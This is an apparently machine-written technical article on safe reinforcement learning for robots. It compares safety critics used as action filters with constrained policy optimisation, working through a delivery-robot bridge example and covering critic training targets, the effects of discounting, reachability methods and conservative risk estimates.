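# Reinforcement learning with a learned safety critic: filtering actions compared with constrained policy optimisation

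## The safety requirement, the safety critic and two ways to use it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a number that scores the outcome. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Engineers have trained walking robots, game-playing programs and chatbots this way. Learning by trial and error is a problem when mistakes cause damage. For example, a robot that learns to walk by falling over may break before it can walk. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem. One of its tools is the safety critic, a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure later.

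Designers use a safety critic in two ways. They can check each action as the agent proposes it and block any whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, or they can put the estimate into the training objective so that the agent learns behaviour whose average risk stays within a budget. Both methods use the same function, and often the same numerical limit, but they meet different safety requirements and can lead a robot to take different routes.

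### States, actions, policies and critics

A small delivery robot carries parcels through a town with a river. At each time step, the robot's state consists of its position, speed, battery charge and sensor readings of the street. The robot takes an action, here a steering and motor command. The state then changes, partly by chance, and the robot receives a reward, a number that the designer assigns to the outcome (a positive one for a delivered parcel, for instance). This setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of each next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy, usually written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent an action for each state, or the probabilities of choosing each of several actions. An episode is one run from the start to a final state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards along the way.

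The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the average over episodes of the total reward

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, according to the general overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84, which favours the quicker route. The overview also gives a second reading of the discount factor, as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. That reading is harmless for parcels. For accidents it has an awkward consequence, because a designer who discounts failures treats a late failure as one that may never arrive.

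Many algorithms learn two functions together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic is usually a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Training shifts the actor towards actions with high estimated returns and corrects the critic using the rewards the agent receives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes actor-critic schemes as the most data-efficient of the methods that search directly for a good policy.

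The same survey distinguishes on-policy algorithms, which learn only from recent experience gathered with the current policy, from off-policy algorithms, which can also learn from old experience stored in a replay buffer. On-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training needs less data. The difference is particularly important for safety because every recorded failure involved damage, such as a broken robot or a ruined parcel, and an off-policy learner can reuse that record many times.

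### From a failure signal to a safety critic

The simplest way to tell an agent about danger is a failure indicator, a signal $I(s)$ that is 1 when state $s$ counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. For the delivery robot, $I(s)=1$ might mean "in the river". The signal is crude, but people can supply it. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) points out that the conditions leading up to a catastrophic failure are hard to specify in advance, whereas anyone can determine that a robot has fallen or dropped an object. The failure indicator is the simplest kind of cost, which is a number that the designer assigns to unsafe states or actions and keeps separate from the reward. A designer might assign a cost of 0.1 to each second on the pavement and 1 to a collision.

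What the indicator lacks is foresight. If the robot rolls down a wet ramp towards the water, the indicator stays at 0 until the splash, although the last action that could have prevented it lies several seconds back. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that violate nothing now can still steer a system into states from which catastrophe is unavoidable. A useful check therefore has to score an action by its consequences, and the safety critic does that. In its most common form it estimates

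$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \Pr\big[\, I(s_k)=1 \text{ for some } k \ge t \;\big|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ \text{then follow } \pi \,\big],$$

the probability that a failure occurs at some point if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. It is a critic in the ordinary sense, with the failure indicator in the place of the reward, so the standard methods for learning Q-functions apply to it. Other safety critics estimate the total future cost, or a safety margin that falls below zero when failure becomes unavoidable.

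The superscript $\pi$ in the formula denotes the policy that chooses the later actions, which matters because the danger of an action depends on what comes after it. Driving onto a narrow bridge, for example, is much riskier if the steering that follows is careless. A safety critic therefore always estimates danger under a particular policy, and two critics trained on the same robot for different policies can disagree about the same action without either being wrong.

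### Refusing actions, or constraining the policy

To use the critic as a gate, the designer picks a threshold $\varepsilon$ and accepts action $a$ in state $s$ only if $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon$. This rule is an admissibility classifier. It can accept a dangerous action (false acceptance) or refuse a safe one (false refusal). When it refuses an action, the robot needs a replacement, such as another draw from the same policy or an action from a recovery policy, which is a second policy meant to steer the robot back to safety. The admissibility classifier and the replacement method together form a safety filter. The filter runs at every step at run time and works with any policy, including one designed without regard to safety.

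When the designer uses the critic as a constraint, the agent can still take any action, but training looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose average value of $Q_{\text{safe}}$, or average total cost, is within the budget. The critic can be switched off after training, because any caution the robot has learned is in the policy's parameters. The policy's actions then go directly to the motors, without a separate component to filter them.

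The literature has no settled name for the gate. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define a recovery set, which contains every pair of state and action whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold. Others call the gate a learned shield or a safety filter. Yu, Yu and Gao (2022), in *Learning Control Admissibility Models with Graph Neural Networks for Multi-Agent Navigation*, train a function $\phi$ and call the action set $\{a : \phi(s,a) \ge 0\}$ admissible. A high score here means a safe action, whereas a high failure probability means an unsafe one, so readers comparing papers have to check the sign. If two gates of this kind cover different hazards, the minimum of their scores is a gate for both, since an action passes the combined test exactly when it passes each one. This let Yu, Yu and Gao train on scenes with at most three agents and then combine the scores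 for crowds of hundreds.

"Shield" originally meant something people build rather than train. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as that a valve, once open, must not close again within three seconds. It adds a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states, which must allow for everything the real environment might do. An algorithm then solves a game in which the environment makes the most damaging moves the model permits, and computes the states from which the agent can still avoid a violation forever. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those states. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Either way, the specification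 holds from the first step of training, however poor the agent still is.

That assurance is only as good as the specification and the model, and someone has to write both. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, show why rules are hard to write by hand with the example of a robot that should avoid hitting itself, except when it is clapping. More varied tasks need more exceptions of this kind. A learned gate replaces the rules and the model with recorded experience, so it can be used on a robot that sees through a camera, but it has no proof of safety. Where there is little experience, the critic's estimate is a guess, and errors in it carry over to the gate. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, distinguish shields from filters differently. They reserve "shield" for constructions over a finite model, and "safety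 filter" for those defined directly on the original states, which are often continuous. In their usage, a filter can also come with a proof if its designer knows enough about the system.

### Three things "safe" can mean

Designers must decide what safety requirement the finished system has to meet before they train a critic. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) distinguish seven common formulations of safety constraints in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Three requirements are enough to separate the two uses of a critic: a cost budget, a limit on the probability of failure, and a ban on failure.

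A cost budget limits the expected total cost of an episode:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $c$ is the cost, $\gamma_c$ its discount factor, $d$ the budget and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ an average over episodes. A decision problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to the constraint having the same mathematical structure as the return, which lets methods for rewards be applied to it with little change. Because the constraint applies to the average, a policy can satisfy the budget even when single episodes far exceed it, as long as enough others stay below it.

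A limit on the probability of failure is closer to how people talk about risk. With $F$ for the set of failure states and $\delta$ for the level that the designer tolerates, it reads

$$\Pr_\pi\big[\, s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \,\big] \le \delta.$$

An episode counts as one failure whether the robot touches a failure state for an instant or stays there for an hour. This requirement is awkward to optimise because "at some time" does not break up into a sum over time steps as a return does. Wachi and colleagues report that most work uses approximations or extra assumptions instead of solving it directly.

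A ban on failure allows no exceptions:

$$\Pr_\pi\big[\, s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \,\big] = 1.$$

Staying out of $F$ at the present moment is not enough here, as the wet ramp shows. The agent needs somewhere it can remain. A controlled-invariant safe set is a set of safe states from which some policy can stay inside the set for ever. For a car approaching a cliff, it contains a state 50 metres from the edge at low speed and leaves out the same position at a speed from which the brakes cannot stop the car in time. Oh and colleagues write $\Omega^*$ for the largest such set and define the safe actions in a state as

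$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : \text{every state that can follow } (s,a) \text{ lies in } \Omega^* \,\}.$$

This is the strict version of an admissible action, which in general is an action after which the safety requirement can still be met. Under a limit $\delta$, an action that carries some risk may be admissible. Under a ban, the word "every" in the definition excludes it, so a gust of wind that tips the robot off the bridge once in a million crossings is enough to make crossing inadmissible. If such a disturbance can occur anywhere, $\Omega^*$ is empty and no policy meets the requirement. Oh and colleagues assume that $\Omega^*$ is not empty, and have in mind systems with unknown but bounded disturbances. Under that and some further assumptions, they prove that a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action would leave $\Omega^*$, does not reduce the agent's long-run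 return below that of the best safe policy.

They also object to CMDPs as a model of safety-critical systems because a budget permits rare catastrophes on individual trajectories. The objection is mathematically correct, but how much it matters depends on what the cost represents. A budget suits scratched paintwork or late parcels, where the operator pays for the total and one bad day is tolerable. An average is a poor description of what anyone wants when the cost represents collisions with pedestrians. However, Wachi and colleagues note that formulations which demand safety with probability 1 usually yield lower rewards.

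### When a budget is a probability

Much of the work on safety critics moves freely between expected cost and probability of failure, and it is worth knowing when this is legitimate. Let the cost be the failure indicator and let $N$ be the number of time steps in an episode that the agent spends in failure states. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

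$$\Pr_\pi[N \ge 1] \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr_\pi[s_t \in F] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[N].$$

A budget of 0.02 on the expected number of failure steps therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.02, but it can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the robot strays into a forbidden zone in one episode out of a hundred and takes ten steps to get out. Its expected number of failure steps is 0.1, so the budget rules out this policy, even though its failure probability of 0.01 is half the allowed maximum.

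The slack disappears if the episode ends at the first failure. Then $N$ can only be 0 or 1, so its average is the probability that it equals 1. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) proved that the risk of entering an error state is an expected total cost of this kind. The equality requires a cost that is 1 at failure and 0 elsewhere, an episode that ends at failure, and no discounting. Thananjeyan and colleagues state the same conditions for their critic.

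Of the three conditions, designers most often break the one on discounting. If a failure occurs at step $T$, a discounted critic records it as $\gamma_c^T$ instead of 1. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a failure at step 100 counts as 0.37. A robot that is certain to drive into the river at step 400 has an expected discounted cost of 0.018, and so satisfies a budget of 0.02. Discounting has practical merits, and Srinivasan and colleagues use it deliberately to limit how far back in time the failure signal spreads. But a discounted critic outputs a risk score that is smaller for failures further in the future, so a threshold of 0.02 on that score does not limit the failure rate to 2 per cent.

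### The bridge and the detour

The delivery robot now reaches the river, where it can take a bridge or a detour. The bridge is short but icy. Crossing it has an expected return of 10, which includes failed crossings, and the robot ends up in the water with probability 0.04. The detour is long but dry, with a return of 6 and no risk of failure. The operator limits the probability of failure to 0.02. Failure has an undiscounted cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the expected cost equals the probability of failure.

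In the CMDP, if the robot crosses with probability $p$, its expected return is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $0.04p$. The return grows with $p$, so the best policy crosses as often as the budget allows. The budget requires $0.04p \le 0.02$, so the robot crosses with probability $0.5$ and earns 8 on average.

A policy that tosses coins, like the one in this example, is typical of constrained Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy without randomness, at least when the states and actions are finite in number. With a constraint, the best policy may have to randomise, as Geibel and Wysotzki explain. If there is only one constraint and the discount factors for reward and cost are equal, it needs to randomise in at most one state, which in this example is the river bank.

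A filter with a perfect critic and a threshold of 0.02 instead rejects crossing every time, because the critic gives it a value of 0.04. The robot always takes the detour, for a return of 6. If the operator finds this too cautious and raises the threshold to 0.05, the filter accepts both routes. A policy trained for return then always crosses, earns 10 and fails twice as often as the budget permits.

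| Method | Share of trips over the bridge | Average return | Failures per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDP with budget 0.02 | one half | 8 | 20 |
| Filter with threshold 0.02 | none | 6 | 0 |
| Filter with threshold 0.05 | all | 10 | 40 |

No threshold produces the middle outcome. Any value below 0.04 closes the bridge and any value from 0.04 upwards opens it, so the return jumps from 6 to 10. The filter could instead open the bridge at random, but the right probability depends on the budget and the average over many trips, and the critic's value for a single action contains neither. A designer who worked out that probability would in effect have solved the CMDP and stored the solution in the filter.

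The critic in the example is exact, so none of these outcomes comes from estimation error. The numbers differ because the CMDP limits the average risk over trips, while the filter limits the risk of each decision. Half of the CMDP's trips run at a risk of 0.04, double the budget. With a threshold of 0.02, the filter lets no trip set out on a route riskier than that. An operator who insures a large fleet and pays for every lost robot may reasonably want to limit the average, but a passenger in one of the vehicles would want the limit on each decision.

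Conversely, a filter can exceed a failure budget that a CMDP would enforce. Suppose the route has five bridges, each with a failure probability of 0.015, and the critic estimates the risk of crossing the present bridge and then taking the detour around every later one. Each crossing then scores 0.015 and passes a threshold of 0.02. If the robot crosses all five, it fails on about 7 per cent of its trips, because $1 - 0.985^5 \approx 0.073$. If the critic instead estimates the risk of crossing every bridge, the first crossing scores 0.073 and the filter rejects it at the same threshold.

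If failure is banned outright, the detour is the only admissible action in the original example. A filter with an exact critic and a threshold of zero enforces this ban, and a CMDP with a budget of zero gives the same answer in theory. When the threshold and budget are above zero, the two uses of the critic differ, and choosing between them requires first deciding whether the limit should hold on average over episodes or at each decision.

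### Where the two uses came from

Both uses have roots in the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, for which the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph. In *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001), Geibel applied the model to fatal states, discounting reward but not the risk of ever entering such a state. His 2005 article with Wysotzki developed this into a learned risk estimate. Work on constraints continued with algorithms for neural-network policies, such as Constrained Policy Optimization (2017). In the same year, Eysenbach and colleagues used a learned value to filter actions. They trained a second policy to return the robot to its starting position, and the robot carried out a proposed action only if that policy's Q-value for it was high enough. With a reward of 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the Q-value is the probability that the robot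 can still get back. Three papers from October 2020 then gave the safety critic its present form. Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL, masked out risky actions and also constrained the policy's updates. Thananjeyan and colleagues kept the critic out of the task policy's objective and used it to decide when a recovery policy takes over. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues trained a critic to overestimate risk on purpose, and used it both to reject actions and to constrain the policy.

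## Training the safety critic: labels, targets and data

A safety critic learns from transitions, each of which records the state, the action, the next state and a label for whether something went wrong during one time step. The failure indicator is the easiest label to collect. A tilt sensor can detect that a walking robot has fallen, and a simulator can record every collision automatically. Sensors cannot detect other hazards, such as a delivery robot frightening a pedestrian, so a person has to watch the recording and label them.

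### Labels from people

Judging step by step is slow, because a robot that acts ten times a second produces 6,000 transitions in ten minutes. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, ask instead for one label per trajectory, safe or unsafe, and train a model to work out which steps were to blame. Let $p_t$ be the model's estimate of the probability that the trajectory is safe up to and including step $t$. Each step then gets the score

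$$\rho_t = \frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \rho_0\,\rho_1 \cdots \rho_T = p_T,$$

with $p_{-1}$ set to 1. The network outputs scores between 0 and 1, and training adjusts them until their product agrees with the label. The loss is cross-entropy, which grows steeply when the model gives a low probability to the label that occurred. Scores of 1, 1, 0.2 and 1 multiply to 0.2, so the third step carries the blame. The negative logarithm of each score can then serve as that step's cost in an ordinary CMDP algorithm.

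Low and Kumar also tried a more obvious model, which learns a cost for every step and a budget for the total. Many combinations of costs and budget fit the same labels, since adding a constant to both the budget and the summed costs changes no prediction. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that model led to an average cost of 284 against a true limit of 25, while the model with multiplied scores led to 17. Across the eight tasks with label counts in the main comparison, the model with multiplied scores used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories per task during training, plus an offline dataset for pre-training. A script produced all of these labels by checking the true cost. Human annotators would be less consistent and would have to watch thousands of recordings.

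The inferred blame usually peaks at or just after the step at which the accumulated cost crosses the limit, so the same minor collision receives little blame early in an episode and much more when the accumulated cost is near the limit. This pattern suits a budget better than a gate, which should react to the danger of the action itself. The scores also describe damage that has already happened, so a critic still has to learn to predict it.

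### A target that looks ahead

If every transition had a correct failure indicator, the simplest approach would be to train a classifier to predict $I(s)$. As Srinivasan and colleagues point out, this kind of supervised learning estimates the label of a single time step. In the earlier wet ramp example, the classifier would correctly output 0 at every step before the splash.

A target that looks ahead comes from splitting the future into the present step and the rest. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the failure probability under policy $\pi$. If $I(s)=1$, the failure has happened and $Q(s,a)=1$. If $I(s)=0$, any failure must come later, and its probability is the average of $Q(s',a')$ over the next state $s'$ and the next action $a'$. One line covers both cases:

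$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

The factor $1-I(s)$ stops the count at the first failure and so keeps $Q$ at or below 1. This is a Bellman equation, which expresses a value at one step through the value at the next. Srinivasan and colleagues add a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

To train a neural network on it, they take recorded transitions and minimise the squared difference between the two sides:

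$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big], \qquad y = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a').$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is a delayed copy of the network, which keeps the target $y$ from moving with every update. Using the critic's own estimates as targets is called bootstrapping. If the robot slides into the river over four steps, the first round of updates raises the score of the last state before the water, the next round raises the score of the state before that, and later rounds do the same for states further up the ramp. The squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, so the critic can learn a probability even though each episode either fails or doesn't. Without discounting, if 4 in 100 crossings end in the water, the score for setting out settles at 0.04.

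### What the discount does to the score

Suppose a robot is in a state from which it will fail in ten steps whatever it does. The true probability of failure is 1, but a perfectly trained critic with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$ outputs $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so a filter with a threshold of 0.4 accepts the robot's action.

| Steps until certain failure | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
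| Score with $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The filter first rejects an action eight steps before the crash, which is too late for this robot but would be early enough for one that can brake in five steps. A threshold $\varepsilon$ on a discounted score detects an inevitable failure only within $\ln\varepsilon / \ln\gamma$ steps, which is 8.7 steps here and 91 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$. The discount factor and threshold therefore determine how early the filter can intervene, which a designer may not notice when choosing them.

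The score is ambiguous as well, because a robot that has a 39 per cent chance of failing at the next step, and is safe for ever if it survives, also scores 0.35. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a partial way to interpret such scores. Its critic receives a reward of 1 for each safe step and a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ at failure, and a lemma converts the resulting value into a lower bound on the expected time to failure. The same argument applied to a discounted failure score $q$ gives an expected time of at least $\ln q/\ln\gamma$ steps, which is about ten steps for a score of 0.35. This guarantee is weak, because the robot with the 39 per cent risk has an infinite expected time to failure and may still fail at the next step.

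Designers keep the discount because it makes the Bellman update a contraction. Each update shrinks the gap between any two candidate critics to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting point. Without a discount, the equation can have several solutions. For example, a critic that outputs 1 everywhere satisfies it. This problem disappears if every episode is certain to end and the critic assigns 0 to a safe ending, but many robots have to run indefinitely.

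### Other targets

A fixed horizon avoids both the discount and bootstrapping. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) label each state in recordings of a simulated four-legged robot by whether the robot got through the next $H$ steps without a failure. They train the critic on these labels with cross-entropy, giving less weight to unsafe examples whose failure lies further off, because those labels are less reliable. An extra term penalises sharp drops in the score between successive safe states. The critic estimates the probability of surviving the next $H$ steps, and training it requires only recordings that run long enough. It does not account for failures after step $H$, but a longer horizon did not always help. When Ju and colleagues trained on flat ground and tested on uneven ground with stronger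 pushes, 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to become too cautious in the new conditions.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, starts from a graded signal instead of a yes or no. Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin, positive in safe states and negative in failure states, such as the distance to the water in metres. The value of an action is the smallest margin that the robot will reach if it behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

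$$Q(s,a) = \min\big\{\,g(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big\}.$$

A negative value means that even the best steering ends in the river. This update is not a contraction either. Jaime Fisac and colleagues therefore introduced a discounted version in 2019, which Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, restate. For a system without random disturbances it reads

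$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\min\big\{\,g(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big\}.$$

The first term mixes in the present margin, which can be positive even when failure is certain. Suppose the robot slides towards the water at one metre per step, cannot stop, and has a margin of −1 once it is in the water. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value is −0.10 at three metres from the bank and +0.31 at four metres, so a filter that accepts positive values accepts a state from which the robot is certain to enter the water five steps later. With $\gamma=0.99$, the sign is correct up to twelve metres.

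In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a critic of this kind, with the sign reversed, for a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom. The robot has too many possible actions to search for the safest one, so they train a second network, the backup actor, to propose it. They call the critic a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate because of the discount and the network's errors.

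The reachability value also assumes that one future follows from each state and action. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that this fits only deterministic settings. They add that the signal is weak, since a policy that removes every violation except the worst one gets no credit for it. Their alternative, the reachability estimation function, is the probability that a given policy ever commits a violation:

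$$\phi(s) = \max\big\{\,I(s),\ \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')]\,\big\}.$$

Because $I(s)$ is 0 or 1 and $\phi$ never exceeds 1, this is the undiscounted failure-probability equation in another notation, averaged over the policy's actions. A critic that outputs 1 everywhere also satisfies it.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, give up the contraction and study the extra solutions. Their critic takes only the values 0 and 1:

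$$b(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

The critic's value is 0 if the robot can still avoid failure forever and 1 if it cannot. Every solution of the equation for this value, except the one that is 1 everywhere, provably marks out a controlled-invariant safe set that the system cannot enter from outside. Any of these solutions is therefore safe to use, even if its set is not the largest possible. Training includes examples known to be safe, such as states near a pendulum's upright balance, to keep the network away from the solution that is 1 everywhere. Each round computes labels from the equation and trains the network until it reproduces all of them. The rounds repeat until the newly computed labels match the network's outputs.

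The proof requires deterministic dynamics, a finite set of actions and a function that satisfies the equation in every state, but training checks the equation only on recorded transitions. In a test on a pendulum with five torques, choosing randomly among the accepted actions was almost perfectly safe. A discounted reachability critic was fully safe only at strict thresholds, which left fewer actions to choose from. A pendulum's state is just an angle and a speed, so the result may not carry over to a robot that relies on camera images.

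Rao and colleagues, in October 2026, proposed an operator that merges the task and safety values. Leaving out the adversarial disturbances that they include, it is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r(s,a),\,g(s)\} + \gamma\min\big\{\,r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')],\ Q^{\pi}_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\,\big\}.$$

The safety value caps the second minimum. If a route has a future reward of 10 but a safety value of 2, the second minimum is 2, and more reward does not raise it. Training is difficult because the dependence is circular. The policy follows from $Q$, the safety value depends on the policy, and a tiny change in $Q$ can switch the best action. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value at a faster rate than the joint value. Their convergence analysis covers finite sets of states and actions, and with neural networks they report almost no violations at test time. Because the operator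 takes the smaller of the margin and the reward, the two must be on comparable scales, and someone has to decide how many metres from the water equal one parcel.

| Critic | What it estimates | Later behaviour it assumes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted failure probability (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Risk, with late failures shrunk | A given policy | Failure indicator |
| Fixed horizon (Ju and colleagues) | Chance of surviving $H$ steps | The policies in the recordings | Outcomes for $H$ steps after each state |
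| Discounted reachability (Zhang and colleagues) | Approximate worst margin | The safest policy | Graded margin, backup actor |
| Reachability estimation (Ganai and colleagues) | Chance of any violation | A given policy | Violation indicator |
| Binary (Castellano and colleagues) | Whether failure is avoidable | The safest policy | Known-safe examples, deterministic dynamics, finite actions |
| Unified (Rao and colleagues) | Task value under a safety ceiling | The policy in training | Margin and reward on one scale |

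### Whose future the critic predicts

A critic that assumes the safest later behaviour accepts an action if the robot could still avoid failure by behaving that way afterwards. This is sound only if something at run time produces that behaviour when necessary, such as a recovery policy or a filter that corrects every later action. A critic for a given policy does not depend on such intervention, but its designer must choose the policy and find suitable data.

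Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a safety critic trained on the whole replay buffer, the obvious source of data, may be too pessimistic. Early in training, the robot acts almost at random. It may roll cautiously towards the river bank and, two steps later, swerve into the water. The critic then learns to associate the cautious approach with failure, although the current policy would have turned away. With enough such recordings, it rates almost every action near the river as dangerous. But without any examples of reckless behaviour, the critic cannot learn which actions are dangerous.

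Their method, SQRL, handles this by estimating risk under the policy as already filtered by the critic. Training takes place in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator or a robot that moves slowly, and repeats a cycle:

1. The unfiltered policy explores for a number of steps. Its objective rewards varied actions, and each failure ends the episode. A large buffer stores the experience, which trains the policy.
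2. The policy then runs for a few episodes with the critic's filter switched on. A second, smaller buffer stores these trajectories.
3. The critic learns from the smaller buffer using the Bellman loss above.

During filtered episodes, Srinivasan and colleagues have the robot look for actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. A robot that always chose the safest action would provide little information about the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the critic has to be accurate. They also tune the threshold and the discount factor at this stage, because trying different values on the real task would be dangerous.

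The critic's failure predictions are based on the filter checking every future action at the threshold used in training. If an operator later relaxes the threshold, the robot will take riskier actions and the critic's scores will be too low. Any change to the threshold therefore calls for retraining the critic, or at least checking it again.

Another way to avoid training on stale behaviour is to keep the old transitions but draw the next action $a'$ from the current policy instead of the recording. The target then reflects the current policy, but that policy may select actions that were never tried in that state, so the critic's estimates of their risk are extrapolated from other data.

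### Overestimating risk on purpose

Left alone, a network's guesses about untried actions can err in either direction, and a guess that is too low lets a dangerous action through. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapt conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method that deliberately underestimates the returns of unfamiliar actions. For risk, caution means erring upwards, so they reverse the sign. Their loss is

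$$L = \alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the recorded data, $y$ the Bellman target and $\alpha$ a positive weight. Training makes $L$ small. Because of the minus sign, the first term does this by raising the scores of actions that the present policy proposes. The second term lowers the scores of recorded actions. If the policy proposes the same actions as the data contains, the two cancel. If it proposes something rare, the upward push wins. The last term is the ordinary squared error, which pulls each score back towards its target, more strongly for actions that occur often in the data.

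For a critic that stores a separate number for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero shows where these forces balance:

$$Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the action's share of the recorded actions in state $s$. Suppose that 95 per cent of the recorded actions at the river bank lead to the detour and 5 per cent to the icy bridge, while the present policy chooses each half the time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bridge's score rises from 0.04 to 0.49. The detour's falls from 0 to about −0.02, which is not even a valid probability.

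The correction is never negative when averaged over the policy's own choices, and here it raises the estimated risk from 0.02 to 0.23. It can be negative for a single action, as it is for the detour. The overestimate therefore holds for the average, which a constraint on the policy uses, but not necessarily for the individual actions that a filter compares with a threshold. If an action is missing from the data, no squared error holds its score down, so only the network's output range and the action's resemblance to recorded actions limit how far the score can rise. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also acknowledge that failures still occur with the limit set to zero, mainly because the critic is inaccurate early in training.

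In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative critics can stall a policy's learning. Many constrained policies improve by following the critic's gradient, which shows how a small change in an action, such as steering, would lower the expected cost. If the critic rates nearly everything as dangerous, the gradient is close to zero or misleading. They compared critics' cost estimates with the true costs on CarGoal2, a simulated driving task. The squared error of the gradient was 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. It was 0.10 for their own critic, which raises its cost estimates mainly where it is uncertain and the predicted cost is high.

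Some results in the same comparison favour conservative critics. They had the lowest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe regions, 0.04 against 0.09 for the ordinary critic and 0.08 for the new one. A filter that only accepts or refuses actions needs that contrast but does not use the slope. On another driving task, CarButton1, the conservative critic also produced the lowest average cost, 5.57 against 6.01 for the new method, but it earned less reward. The difference in cost was much smaller than the spread between runs, and both methods exceeded the limit of 5.

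How much the objection matters also depends on the learning algorithm. Bethell and colleagues build on DDPG, which updates the policy directly from the critic's slope. Bharadhwaj and colleagues update the policy using the difference between an action's score and the average score in that state, so inflating all the scores equally has no effect on the update. Flattening the differences between the scores would harm both methods.

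The new method selects the transitions the critic is least certain about and creates artificial cost targets for them by interpolating from neighbours with confident predictions. This works if danger changes gradually, but the targets can be wrong where neighbouring positions have very different risks, such as at the edge of a quay.

### How training goes wrong, and how it shows

A critic with few failures to learn from can reach a low loss by rating everything as safe. If one transition in 1,000 is unsafe, such a critic is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy hides this fault, so a better test is to replay recorded failures and check whether the critic's score rose while there was still time to act. Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of every training batch from each. The critic then trains on enough failures, but its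 scores overstate how likely failure is. If 1 state in 100 is unsafe but unsafe states make up half of every batch, a state with a true failure probability of 0.01 scores 0.5, and the threshold has to allow for this.

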